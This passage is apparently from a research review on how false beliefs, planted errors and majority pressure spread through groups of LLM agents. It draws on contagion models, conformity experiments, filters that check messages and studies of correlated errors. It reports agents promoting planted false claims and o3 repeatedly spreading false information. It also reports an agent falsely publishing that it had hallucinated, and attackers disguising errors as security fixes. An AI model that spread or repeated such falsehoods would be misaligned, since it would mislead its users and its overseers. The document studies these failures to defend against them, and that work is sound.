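*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) [1 − Πⱼ(1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product runs over the agents whose messages *i* reads. *β* is the chance that one message from an agent with the error passes it on, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. In teams of five where everyone read everyone else, the best fit was *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025. An agent with four colleagues who hold the error would then have an 84% chance of adopting it in a single round, because the model treats each copy as a fresh attempt to persuade. It would have only a 2.5% chance of dropping it.

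A low *δ* would be expected in that calibration because it used a meaningless codeword, which gave agents no factual reason to object. But *δ* was still at most 0.02 when Xie and colleagues fitted the model to records of actual attacks, where the false claims had meaning.

Their rule for predicting whether a small error will grow is less convincing. Under this rule, an error grows at first if *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ*, the spectral radius of the network, reflects how strongly messages can multiply as they circulate. In a one-way chain no message returns to an earlier agent, so *ρ* is zero and the rule predicts no growth, which would lead a designer relying on it to conclude that chains are safe. But the codeword reached 92% of the agents in such a chain.

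### Whether different agents help

If all the agents in a group run on the same model, they are likely to start with the same mistakes. Savcisens and colleagues studied whether variety in a group changes what happens to those mistakes. They ran 2,560 simulations, called CoevolveSim, each with 48 agents that judged whether a medical statement, such as "this drug treats asthma", was correct. In each of ten rounds, an agent learned its neighbors' job titles and how many of them agreed, disagreed or were unsure, then answered again.

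The simulations compared identical agents, identical agents with different job titles, and a mixture of 15 models from the Llama-3 family, 14 of them with extra training in fields such as medicine, chemistry or mathematics. Agents with job titles changed their minds more often, but mostly back and forth, and the level of agreement in the group barely changed. This result is hard to interpret because 65% of those groups agreed completely before any discussion.

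In groups that mixed different models, an average of about 70% of agents gave the most common answer at the start, and this share rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Some agents consistently had more influence than others. Whether an agent's job title matched its training made no detectable difference to agreement, so a mathematics model that introduced itself as a doctor had about the same effect on the group as one with an accurate title.

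The agents in these simulations saw only each other's answers, with no reasons or new evidence about the drug, yet most of their disagreement disappeared by the last round. The answer they agreed on could still be wrong. A team that uses different models to get independent opinions should therefore collect those opinions before the agents talk to each other.

Savcisens and colleagues found that agreement rose slightly more in random networks than in clustered ones, where an agent's neighbors tend to be neighbors of each other. This small effect of network shape is compatible with the large effect of position in Xie and colleagues' teams, because neither the random nor the clustered networks send all their messages through a single coordinator.

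### Errors that outlast their source

Agents with memories and a shared library can keep an error going by themselves. People sometimes share a detailed memory of something that never happened, called the Mandela effect. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that nearly all the agents it tested were highly vulnerable to a version of this, especially on ambiguous or specialised questions. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked such beliefs through whole groups.

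In one experiment with groups of six agents, one agent had instructions to promote a false claim and the other five did not. Each of the 540 claims assigned an invented thing to a category, for example a product to a certain range. In every round, an agent searched a simulated web, read its neighbors' messages, gave its opinion, and updated its private memory. An agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find in their next search.

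When simply asked about the claims, the models accepted between 0% and 9% of them. After ten rounds in a group, they accepted between 34% and 96%, depending on the model and the network. Not all of this increase comes from the group, because the agents could also read false articles that the models answering alone never saw. A single agent that searched the same web might also have believed many of the claims.

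For most models, the final result was similar whether all the agents could talk to each other, were arranged in a tree-shaped hierarchy, or belonged to two separate communities. A likely reason is that they all searched the same web, so an agent could read the claim in an article by an agent it had never spoken to. A company that separates its agents into teams but gives them one shared knowledge base could have the same problem.

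Yu and colleagues then silenced the promoter halfway through but left its articles and the other agents' memories in place. Over the remaining rounds, acceptance changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility. They ran this test on two small models, so stronger ones might recover better. The agents also had no way to find independent evidence, because the only web pages about the invented things were ones the agents had written. In the Village, by contrast, the agents could search for the contact list, and people told them it wasn't there.

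The agents in a group mostly accepted or rejected a claim together. In fully connected groups running on Claude Sonnet 5, 34.0% of the agents accepted on average, and all five accepted in 32.5% of cases. Five independent agents with the same acceptance rate would all have accepted less than 1% of the time. Some claims probably fooled every copy of the model, and the agents also influenced each other, so acceptance by all five was hardly better evidence than acceptance by one.

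### What slows the spread

Less plausible claims spread less, but the difference is small. The Qwen models, a family of Chinese open models, accepted 98% of highly plausible claims and 82% of those that Yu and colleagues classed as impossible. A claim's subject made more difference. The models accepted 98% of claims about commerce but 72% of those about mathematics, where an agent can sometimes detect a contradiction without looking anything up.

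General warnings helped little. A reminder to think independently and judge the evidence reduced acceptance of the claim from 84.4% to 79.7%, and labels marking the original web pages as official reduced it only to 83.4%. Corrections of the specific claim worked much better. After the promoter stopped, Yu and colleagues added articles refuting the claim to the web, and acceptance fell to 57.1%. When they instead sent a correction to every agent, it fell to 27.8%. A direct message reaches an agent whatever it searches for, whereas the agent has to find a refuting article among those that support the claim.

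Even so, more than a quarter of the agents still accepted a false claim after receiving the correction. All five agents still accepted it in 10.9% of cases, down from 81.5%, so many groups went from agreeing on the error to being divided about it. The corrections came from whoever runs the platform, who already knew the truth, so these figures don't show that a group could have produced the correction itself.

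Xie and colleagues tried to stop errors earlier, with a filter that checks each message before other agents can read it. The filter splits the message into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that the record supports. If the record contradicts a claim, the filter sends the message back to its sender for a rewrite, along with the evidence. If the record doesn't settle a claim, the filter either checks it further or passes it on with a warning and keeps it out of the record.

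The fastest version of the filter kept 89% of the finished results free of the planted error, and the strictest version kept 94% free of it. When agents instead reviewed their own messages before sending them, only 32% of results were free of the error. Self-review kept between 73% and 100% of results clean when the false claim was blunt, but between 1% and 19% when it was disguised as a policy or a security fix. The fastest filter kept at least 58% clean under the same disguises.

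The filter worked because it could block messages. Xie and colleagues also tested a version that examined every claim but could not block messages, and only 3.1% of its results were clean, compared with 2.2% for teams with no defence.

The strictest version of the filter used about 4.5 times as much text processing per successful run as self-review, and the fastest used about 1.7 times as much. The filter also depended on a knowledge base that the researchers had built for it. Without one, it would have to find the right answers elsewhere or let many uncertain claims through.

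Timing probably matters too, though the evidence is weaker. Xie and colleagues report that a team had produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated work when a correction came at step 2, and 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6. A late correction therefore leaves more to clean up, but this doesn't show that agents resist it more. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*, a mathematical analysis, finds that when a correction is too strong for its delay, agents reacting to outdated information may swing back and forth instead of settling on the truth.

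### Whether newer models spread fewer errors

In tests by Yu and colleagues, the recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI accepted fewer false claims than the other models but were far from immune. The table shows how often each model accepted a claim when asked directly and after ten rounds in a group, averaged over the three networks.

| Model | Asked directly | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% |
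| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% |

Size alone did not make models better at rejecting false claims in a group. Among the Qwen models, the smallest accepted the fewest. A model's answers to direct questions were also a poor guide to how it would behave among other agents. Qwen3-32B rejected every false claim when asked directly, but accepted more than any other model in the table when it was in a group with a shared web.

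A group also has fewer errors to spread if its members make fewer of them. Tekofsky reports that agents from late 2025 made things up less than those from earlier in the year, and that GPT-5.2 had not invented resources the way o3 did. The comparison is informal, because the Village runs one copy of each model and gives it new goals over time. The project's staff eventually removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months, so the remaining agents also had less false information to resist.

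Village agents catch some mistakes. Kozobarich observes that within a single session they often notice that something doesn't match what they thought they had done, and go back to their action logs to check. But a check can also replace a true belief with a false one. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes a case from November 2025. Davis had left a comment about gullibility on Claude Opus 4.5's blog, and Opus told the other agents that it had replied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 confused itself with Opus, looked for the comment on its own blog, and didn't find it. It told the group that the comment did not appear to exist and called this the fourth "false completion" of the day.

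Opus correctly pointed out that the comment would have been on its own blog, and went to look. It misread the website's layout and concluded that it had imagined its reply. It wrote a second reply, found the first one soon afterwards, and still published an article in which it said it had hallucinated. Opus corrected the record with the other agents only after a human reader told it that both replies were real. Davis notes that the more capable model had deferred to a less capable one that sounded more certain.

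## How majority pressure keeps a wrong belief in place

In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, agents kept believing a false claim partly because their own notes and a shared web supported it. Agents with no notes and nothing to read can also keep a false belief, because they see what the others think. Conformity is an agent's tendency to adopt a view because most others hold it, regardless of the reasons for it. It can keep a whole group agreed on a view that most of its members would reject on their own.

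*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) studied majority pressure in groups of 50 agents. Each agent supported one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, one randomly chosen agent read a list of the other agents and their opinions, then replied with the opinion it now supported. The prompt contained no arguments and no instruction to agree. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and the study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions.

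### Two forces on each agent

Call the opinions A and B. If *a* of the *N* agents support A and *b* support B, the group's average opinion is *m* = (*a* − *b*)/*N*. This is 1 when everybody supports A, 0 when the group is evenly split, and −1 when everybody supports B. For almost all models and opinions, the chance that an agent picks A closely followed the formula

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}.

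Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so *P* runs from 0 to 1. The agent's own bias, *h*, is positive if the agent leans toward A and negative if it leans toward B. The bias is on the same scale as *m*, so a bias of 0.2 affects an agent as much as seeing a tenth of the group move from B to A. De Marzo and colleagues call *β* the majority force. An agent with *β* = 0 picks at random, and one with a very large *β* nearly always picks A if *m* + *h* is positive and B if it is negative. A high *β* therefore makes an agent follow its own bias more reliably when the group is split.

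The group settles when the agents' new choices leave the average where it was, which happens when

*m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)].

Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the rest. If *β* is 1 or less, a group of agents with any bias has only one place to settle, on the side that they lean toward. A majority on the other side can last only if *β* > 1 and

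|*h*| < √(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) artanh √(1 − 1/*β*),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. In words, the pull of the majority has to be strong enough and the agents' own bias weak enough. Such a majority is stable in the sense that it lasts a very long time. In a small group, an unusual run of choices could still end it.

### A group that gets stuck

Suppose A is the better view, *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.15. An agent that sees an evenly split group picks A with probability ½[tanh(0.3) + 1], or about 65%. A wrong majority can still last, because *h* is below 0.266, the limit for *β* = 2.

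The equation for *m* now has three solutions: 0.98, −0.31 and −0.91. At 0.98, 99% of the agents hold the better view, and at −0.91, 95% hold the worse one. The middle solution is a tipping point, at which about 66% of the agents hold the worse view. A group of 50 that starts with 30 agents holding the worse view will probably correct itself, but a group that starts with 40 will probably end up with about 48.

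Agents in the stuck group pick the better view in about one of every 22 choices. An agent that does so sees 47 or 48 others who disagree, and it will almost certainly switch back the next time it chooses. The same pressure is useful when the majority is right. In a group where 99% hold the better view, an agent picks the worse one only about 1% of the time, compared with 35% when the group is evenly split.

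If the bias were somewhat stronger, at *h* = 0.3, an agent facing an even split would pick the better view 77% of the time, and no wrong majority could last, however large it was at the start.

### What the models did

Google's open model Gemma 3 27B leaned toward "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", and its groups consistently settled on self-identification when they started evenly split. When 70% of the agents started on the other side, some groups stayed there, and when 90% did, nearly all stayed. But when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma's groups always returned to renewable energy. Llama 3.1 8B groups always returned to the side their model favored on the gender question, too.

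According to the formula, a wrong majority could last on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested this on 20 random pairs per model, starting ten groups per pair with 95% of the agents on the side the model leaned against. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs where groups stayed stuck from those where they recovered. Rewording the prompt kept the shape of the curve but could move a pair across the boundary, so the percentages are less reliable than the formula.

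The "wrong" side in these experiments is only the side that the model leans against. Many of the pairs are contested political questions, and one is cats versus dogs, so the study doesn't show groups agreeing on factual errors. De Marzo and colleagues also estimated each model's bias from answers it gave when shown a list of other agents, which may differ from what it would say alone. The prompt did not tell an agent which opinion it had supported before. An agent that remembers its view and the reasons for it might give in less.

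### Agreement with and without a right answer

*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026), an August article on the psychology news site PsyPost, described this study and two others from the same research group. The earliest of the three, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), isolated the majority's influence by using random letters as the options, so that the agents had no reason to prefer one. Each agent started with one letter and then chose again about ten times, after seeing what all the others had chosen.

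In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in every simulation. Agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did, and those running on Llama 3 70B came close, but the simulations ended before they fully agreed. For most models, the majority force fell as groups grew, while the force needed for full agreement rose from about 2 for 50 agents to 3.5 for 1,000. The largest group that could reliably agree was therefore about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the level needed at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

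The study of opinion pairs suggests that a very large group's difficulty agreeing doesn't make it safe from a shared error. In the three models it tested at different group sizes, the majority force stayed level or rose as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, and the agents' own bias tended to weaken. Larger models also tended to follow the majority more than smaller ones from the same family.

The remaining study, *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026), used questions with a right answer. The researchers showed 12 open models simple pictures and asked, for example, which of two colored squares matched a third. For each model, they kept only the pictures it always got right by itself, then told it that other participants had given the wrong answer. As the number of participants grew, some models came to give the wrong answer nearly every time. The models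 followed the majority more often when the two colors were harder to tell apart. A model's initial confidence in the right answer made no consistent difference.

Most of the models also conformed more when told that the other participants would see their answers. This suggests that some agents would answer differently in private, and that polling them separately could reveal disagreement. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for such disagreement inside the models by measuring how strongly agents that had given in still represented their original premise. In one small Qwen model, where 8% of agents gave in, this representation was no weaker in those agents than in agents whose peers had agreed with them. In a Llama model, where 90% gave in, it was only 6% as strong. But just mentioning an alternative to Llama weakened the representation about as much, so the result doesn't show that Llama had dropped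 its original view.

The apparent identity of the others also matters. Bellina and colleagues found that models followed "scientists" and "judges" more than "kids" and "chatbots", which would be reassuring for groups of AI agents because they would be less swayed by each other. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told models that they were AI assistants and found nearly the opposite. Across 12 open models, a wrong majority of AI assistants swayed 17.4% of answers, compared with 11.8% for a majority of humans and 13.3% for a majority with no label. This setup is closer to a real team of agents, whose members usually know that they are all AI systems.

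In the study of opinion pairs, the agents stated positions on policy and matters of taste, and nobody asked them to help with anything harmful. Dolan describes the study as a test of whether models' ethical guardrails hold up in a group, but it was narrower than that. A group that can settle on a political view its members lean against might also settle on a harmful plan. However, models may have a much stronger bias against harmful plans, and a strong bias prevents a group from getting stuck on a position its members lean against.

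### How many dissenters free a stuck group

De Marzo and colleagues extended their model to include steadfast agents, which never change their opinion. Let *z* be the number of steadfast agents divided by the number of ordinary ones. If they all support A, the average opinion of the whole group, *M*, settles where

*M* = tanh[*β*(*M* + *h*)] + *z*(1 − *M*).

In the example with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.15, the wrong majority cannot last once *z* exceeds about 0.074, so four steadfast dissenters are enough to bring 50 ordinary agents to the better view. The group keeps that view even if the dissenters then leave. Turning 50 agents from the better view to the worse one takes 17 steadfast supporters of the worse view. Even a slight lean toward the truth among agents therefore gives dissenters who are right a large advantage over attackers.

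The study measured such tipping points by putting 50 ordinary agents together with 30 steadfast ones on one side, gradually replacing the steadfast agents with 30 on the other side, then reversing the process and recording where the majority flipped. This covers both freeing a group and corrupting it, and on average the flips happened close to where the formula predicted. De Marzo and colleagues were mainly interested in attackers, though, and report no typical number for freeing a stuck group. They do report that fewer than 10% was sometimes enough to tip one. In one demonstration, 35 steadfast agents turned a Gemma group against the side it favored on the gender question, and the group kept its new position after they left. On renewable energy, the group went back to its original side as soon as the steadfast agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

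The researchers had programmed these dissenters never to give in. An ordinary agent in the example's stuck group would pick the better view about 5% of the time, so it needs another reason to keep dissenting, such as an instruction or evidence that the others lack.

The share of dissenting agents needed to convert a group also varies widely in experiments on conventions. Agents meet in pairs and score points for choosing the same word, and eventually the whole group uses one word. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes tests with added agents that always used the other word. The share of these agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the word. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) cites 25% for a comparable experiment with humans.

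Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on networks, using the recorded choice probabilities of four models. On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn the group's word was 3% if they had the most connections, 16% if they sat at random positions, and 35% if they had the fewest. A dissenter at the edge of a large organisation of agents may therefore need many more allies than one at its center. It was also usually easier to overturn the word that agents were less inclined to choose, which agrees with the example above, although neither word in this game is true or false. In Llama groups, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were often enough to overturn that word.

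A single dissenter has less predictable effects. Soffer and colleagues cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people under group pressure gave an obviously wrong answer about 32% of the time, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person answered correctly. In Bellina and colleagues' color task, conformity also fell markedly when a fifth of the other answers were correct. But Soffer and colleagues found that one correct ally from the same group as the wrong majority made no difference to the model's conformity. When the majority belonged to the model's own group and the ally to another, the model followed the majority more often, in 21.4% of cases instead of 16.7%. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) also reports that a Qwen model conformed more when one of six agents disagreed with the others.

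### Whether forced choices overstate conformity

When an agent must choose between two short labels, and its only evidence is a list of other agents' choices, it may also take the list as a hint about which label it is expected to choose. In real work, an agent can check by opening the file or running the program, and it can explain why it disagrees.

De Marzo accepts part of this objection, telling Dolan that the setup is "deliberately minimal: two arbitrary options, no memory, no stakes, no correct answer". But he replies that goals and rewards should make coordination easier. That is plausible when agents choose between two letters and only agreement matters. His reply doesn't address the evidence that comes with a real task, which can lead an agent to disagree with the majority. The picture experiments answer the objection better, because the models had evidence they could read perfectly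 and still often followed the others. However, they had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first.

When Soffer and colleagues asked models to reason before answering, the share of answers that switched to a wrong majority fell from 13.3% to 6.7%. De Marzo and colleagues had turned reasoning off or minimized it in the models that offered it, so their figures may be too high for agents that think before they answer. If reasoning lowered *β* moderately in the example above, from 2 to 1.5, and left *h* the same, the wrong majority could no longer last.

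Other tests suggest that the effect also appears when agents share more than bare labels. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), agents in the word game gave short reasons for their choices, and larger groups were still more likely to settle on one particular word. In the version without reasons, a group could even settle on a word its members had not initially preferred. Llama agents leaned toward "straight" over "gay" at the start, but groups of six or more settled on "gay". *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) also describes open-ended debates in which agents drifted toward the position with more supporters.

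Hu and Qu (2026) raise a different objection in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, that much of the effect may have nothing to do with a group. They had six small open models answer a question, read six lines stating a wrong answer, and answer again. With no speaker named, the lines overturned 66.5% of the initially correct answers. Attributing them to a panel of experts raised this to 79.4%, and attributing them to numbered people lowered it to 57.4%. Asking the models to double-check overturned 10.3%. In two of the models, the effect was still large without a list of options to choose from.

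So these models may respond mainly to repeated text, and "majority pressure" may be a misleading name for this effect. Groups of agents would still be at risk, because agents fill each other's context with repeated statements. One agent that posts the same claim six times could influence the others about as much as six agents, and hiding the agents' names would probably not help much. Repeating the correct answer in six lines also fixed 63.1% of the wrong answers.

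Most of these experiments used small or old models. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent ones, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled a blank in a sentence 100 times. It then chose between two of the possible words, first alone and later after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

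All six models conformed, but only toward plausible words. When the majority's word was one the model sometimes wrote itself, ten participants raised its share of the answers by an average of 49 percentage points, ranging from 33 for Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the model had never written the word but it was close in meaning to the model's favorite, the share rose by 30 points. When the word was far in meaning from the favorite, the share did not rise. Going from five participants to ten made little difference.

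Several words could reasonably fill each blank, so the models were not giving up a right answer for a wrong one. Still, the pattern suggests that a majority of current agents could not persuade another agent of something absurd but could keep it believing a plausible mistake. The OpenAI agents mistakenly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts, which was plausible because a published paper supported it. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou also suggest, but did not test, that a few agents could lead a model far from its own judgement through a series of small, plausible steps.

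## Whether agents notice errors in what other agents tell them

Before an agent can object to another agent's claim, it has to notice the error. If it hasn't seen the evidence for the claim, it can usually do this only by comparing the claim with its own observations, the other agent's past record, or what other agents report. This doesn't work if the agent has nothing to compare the claim with, or if all the agents have made the same mistake.

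### Catching a liar by comparing reports

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, which described overlapping parts of the world, such as the speed of a route. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

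The overlap allows an agent to find the liar. Suppose one scout reports that traffic on a road is moving at 90 km/h and another reports 30. The agent can tell that somebody is wrong, but not who. If a third scout also reports 30, the first has contradicted two others and is probably the liar. The agent can then ignore that scout's reports, even about roads no other scout has seen.

Anthropic compared its models with two fixed strategies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, so in this example it would put the speed at 50 km/h and wrongly pick this road over one where traffic moves at 40 km/h. "Learn who lies" drops a scout's reports once that scout has contradicted two others. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5, the best model in the test, stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better, and the ranking was the same in four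 scenarios.

The test scores decisions, so a model could do well by ignoring extreme reports without working out who was lying. It is also easier than most real work because the three honest scouts never make mistakes. In a real team, several agents may share the same false belief.

*ExComm* (2026) estimated how often one agent's mistakes contradict another agent's beliefs. Four copies of a small Gemini model worked separately on the same problems, and other models classified the mistakes they made along the way. About 72% of the mistakes on competition mathematics and 67% on research tasks conflicted with something another copy believed. Another copy shared the mistake in 6% and 14% of cases, respectively, and in the rest no other copy had a view. Comparing beliefs could therefore have exposed most of the mistakes, although the agents would still have had to work out which copy was right.

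Models can also judge sources well when they have a record of past interactions. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that most of the models tested could use such a record to identify their most reliable peer more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions.

But an agent can miss an error even when it has the evidence needed to catch it. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions with the material needed to answer them, such as retrieved documents, and then added a draft answer from another agent. Of the questions that models answered correctly without the draft, they got 11% wrong after seeing it, and as many as 32% for one combination of model and test. In 77 of the 82 cases the researchers checked, the model had adopted the draft's exact wrong answer.

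In one test, relabelling the draft as the output of an unverified tool made no detectable difference, which fits Hu and Qu's suggestion that models respond to text more than to its source. An instruction to put the evidence first didn't help either, and a general warning helped only a little. Telling the model where the error was helped most. The models could often fix a mistake once they were told where it was, which suggests that noticing it was harder.

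### Evidence that only one agent has

Anthropic's second experiment tested whether a group can notice that its shared conclusion is wrong when no one has lied. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four know the same three good things about Ann, and each knows a different good thing about Ben. Each agent sees three points for Ann and one for Ben, but together they have four for Ben. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

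In the experiment, groups of four agents discussed choices of this kind, such as which property to buy, and then voted. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly 100% of the time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups running on the other models in 17% to 36%. The other models' groups did worse than chance because the facts that all four agents knew pointed to the wrong option.

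Groups of people have the same difficulty. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis which found that groups spend much more of their discussion on what everybody already knows than on what only one person knows. In an experiment described in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups chose the worse option most of the time, even when they had a financial incentive to choose well.

To get the right answer, the agent with the decisive fact has to realise that it matters and mention it, and the others have to take it seriously. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, built a model of when this happens. Let *c* be the chance that an agent which disagrees with the majority publicly states the majority's answer anyway. Let *a* be the chance that an agent which does this also comes to give that answer in private. Finally,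 let *γ* be how much more often visible dissent moves agents toward the right answer than away from it. If nearly everybody starts out wrong, each round of discussion multiplies the small share of agents that are right by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

The first change is the loss of agents that give in, and the second is the gain from those that speak up. The right answer spreads only if the gain is larger, which requires

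*c* < *γ*/(*γ* + *a*).

For example, with *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the group can recover only if agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time.

In tests with nine models, discussion helped less as *c* rose above this limit. Telling agents to answer honestly made them hide their disagreement less. Models that reason before answering often voiced disagreement, but they were quick to adopt the majority's answer in private. They tended to share clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that didn't, so the others never saw the facts that could have shown them their mistake.

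Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful, which seems to contradict Soffer and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes a model less likely to follow a wrong majority. The difference may be due to the tasks. In a hidden profile, most of the facts an agent can see support the wrong answer, so reasoning carefully about them can lead the agent to that answer.

### Why more suspicion does not solve both problems

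Making agents more suspicious would help them in the first experiment and hurt them in the second, and Anthropic points out that making them more trusting would do the reverse. In the first, the scout that disagrees with the others is the liar, so agents should discount what it says. In the second, which uses hidden-profile groups, the agent that disagrees may have the decisive fact, and the group will make the wrong decision if the others discount it.

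An agent could judge a report better by checking what it contradicts. The lying scout contradicts what other scouts have observed, whereas an agent that brings up a new fact about Ben contradicts only what the others have concluded, because none of them has seen this fact. A liar could still report only things that nobody else can see, and then the agent would need to know how reliable that source has been. Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so a model does not have to get worse at one task to improve at the other.

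Gong and colleagues measured how removing another agent's draft affects accuracy. Removing a wrong draft raised accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the test, while removing a correct one lowered it by 21 to 25. So if an agent discards the drafts it finds suspicious, its accuracy will fall unless at least about 66% of those drafts are wrong on one of the tests, and 94% on another.

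Agents can also check each other's work too much. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, wrote 324 scenarios in which an agent decides whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or replace it. The rules and costs are explicit, so the researchers could calculate the best decision at every stage. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision at all three stages in 314 scenarios. Most of the other six models checked too much. In 32 scenarios where it was best not to pay for a test, Gemini 3.8 Flash paid for one 26 times and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 29 times. More than half of the unnecessary tests across all the models would have been useless even if they were free, because no result could have improved the next decision.

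These models did not believe everything they were told, but they were poor at deciding when to act on their doubts. Agents in a real team seldom know how often a partner fails or how much harm a mistake will do, so the decision is probably harder for them.

### Why copies of one model miss the same errors

Copies of a model in similar situations tend to do similar things, even when they have many options. Anthropic describes agents that gave their code the same name, and a writing workshop in which several agents, given no guidance about the subject, each called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive. More than half chose a program that simulates light or one that translates its own code, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each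 other.

Agents that make similar decisions can also overload a shared system. When agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity, they all kept asking for access, up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

The effect on a vote is easy to calculate. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that exactly *k* of them are right is

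C(5, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁵⁻ᵏ,

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* agents out of five. This comes to 31% for three, 36% for four and 17% for five, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. Five identical agents always vote the same way, so their majority is right only 70% of the time.

The difference is even larger for noticing errors. Five independent agents are all wrong only 0.2% of the time, compared with 30% for five identical agents. When the identical agents are wrong, none of them disagrees. A unanimous answer is therefore about 99% likely to be right if the agents are independent, but only 70% likely if they are identical.

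Copies of a more accurate model may be worse at catching one another's mistakes. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026), three copies of a model inferred things about a teammate, such as which conventions it followed in a card game. A copy of GPT-5.4-mini misread the teammate 32% of the time, and all three copies did so 16% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, these figures were 11% and 9%. So when one copy of Opus was wrong, both of the others were also wrong about four times in five, compared with half the time for GPT-5.4-mini. If the errors had been independent, all three copies of Opus would have been wrong only 0.15% of the time.

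### How far errors coincide across models

Using different models helps, but less than their number suggests. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent opinions that a group is worth:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *n* is the size of the group and *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of two members. If *ρ* is 0, the group is worth *n* opinions, and if *ρ* is 1, it is worth one.

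*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models on rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty answers from one model were worth 1.1 independent estimates, and averaging them typically reduced the model's error by less than 2%. For answers from different models the correlation was 0.59, so thirty of them would be worth about 1.7 independent estimates. The models were fairly small and had their reasoning modes turned off, but the results show how little a group gains if its members are wrong in the same direction.

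*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. The majority vote was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model, whereas judges with the same individual accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, and even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. But Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and people often disagree about these questions. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from the models interpreting the instructions differently from people.

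Models from one family usually make somewhat more similar errors than models from different families, but a team that mixes families may still miss nearly as many errors. Suppose two agents accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims they read. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that the share both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

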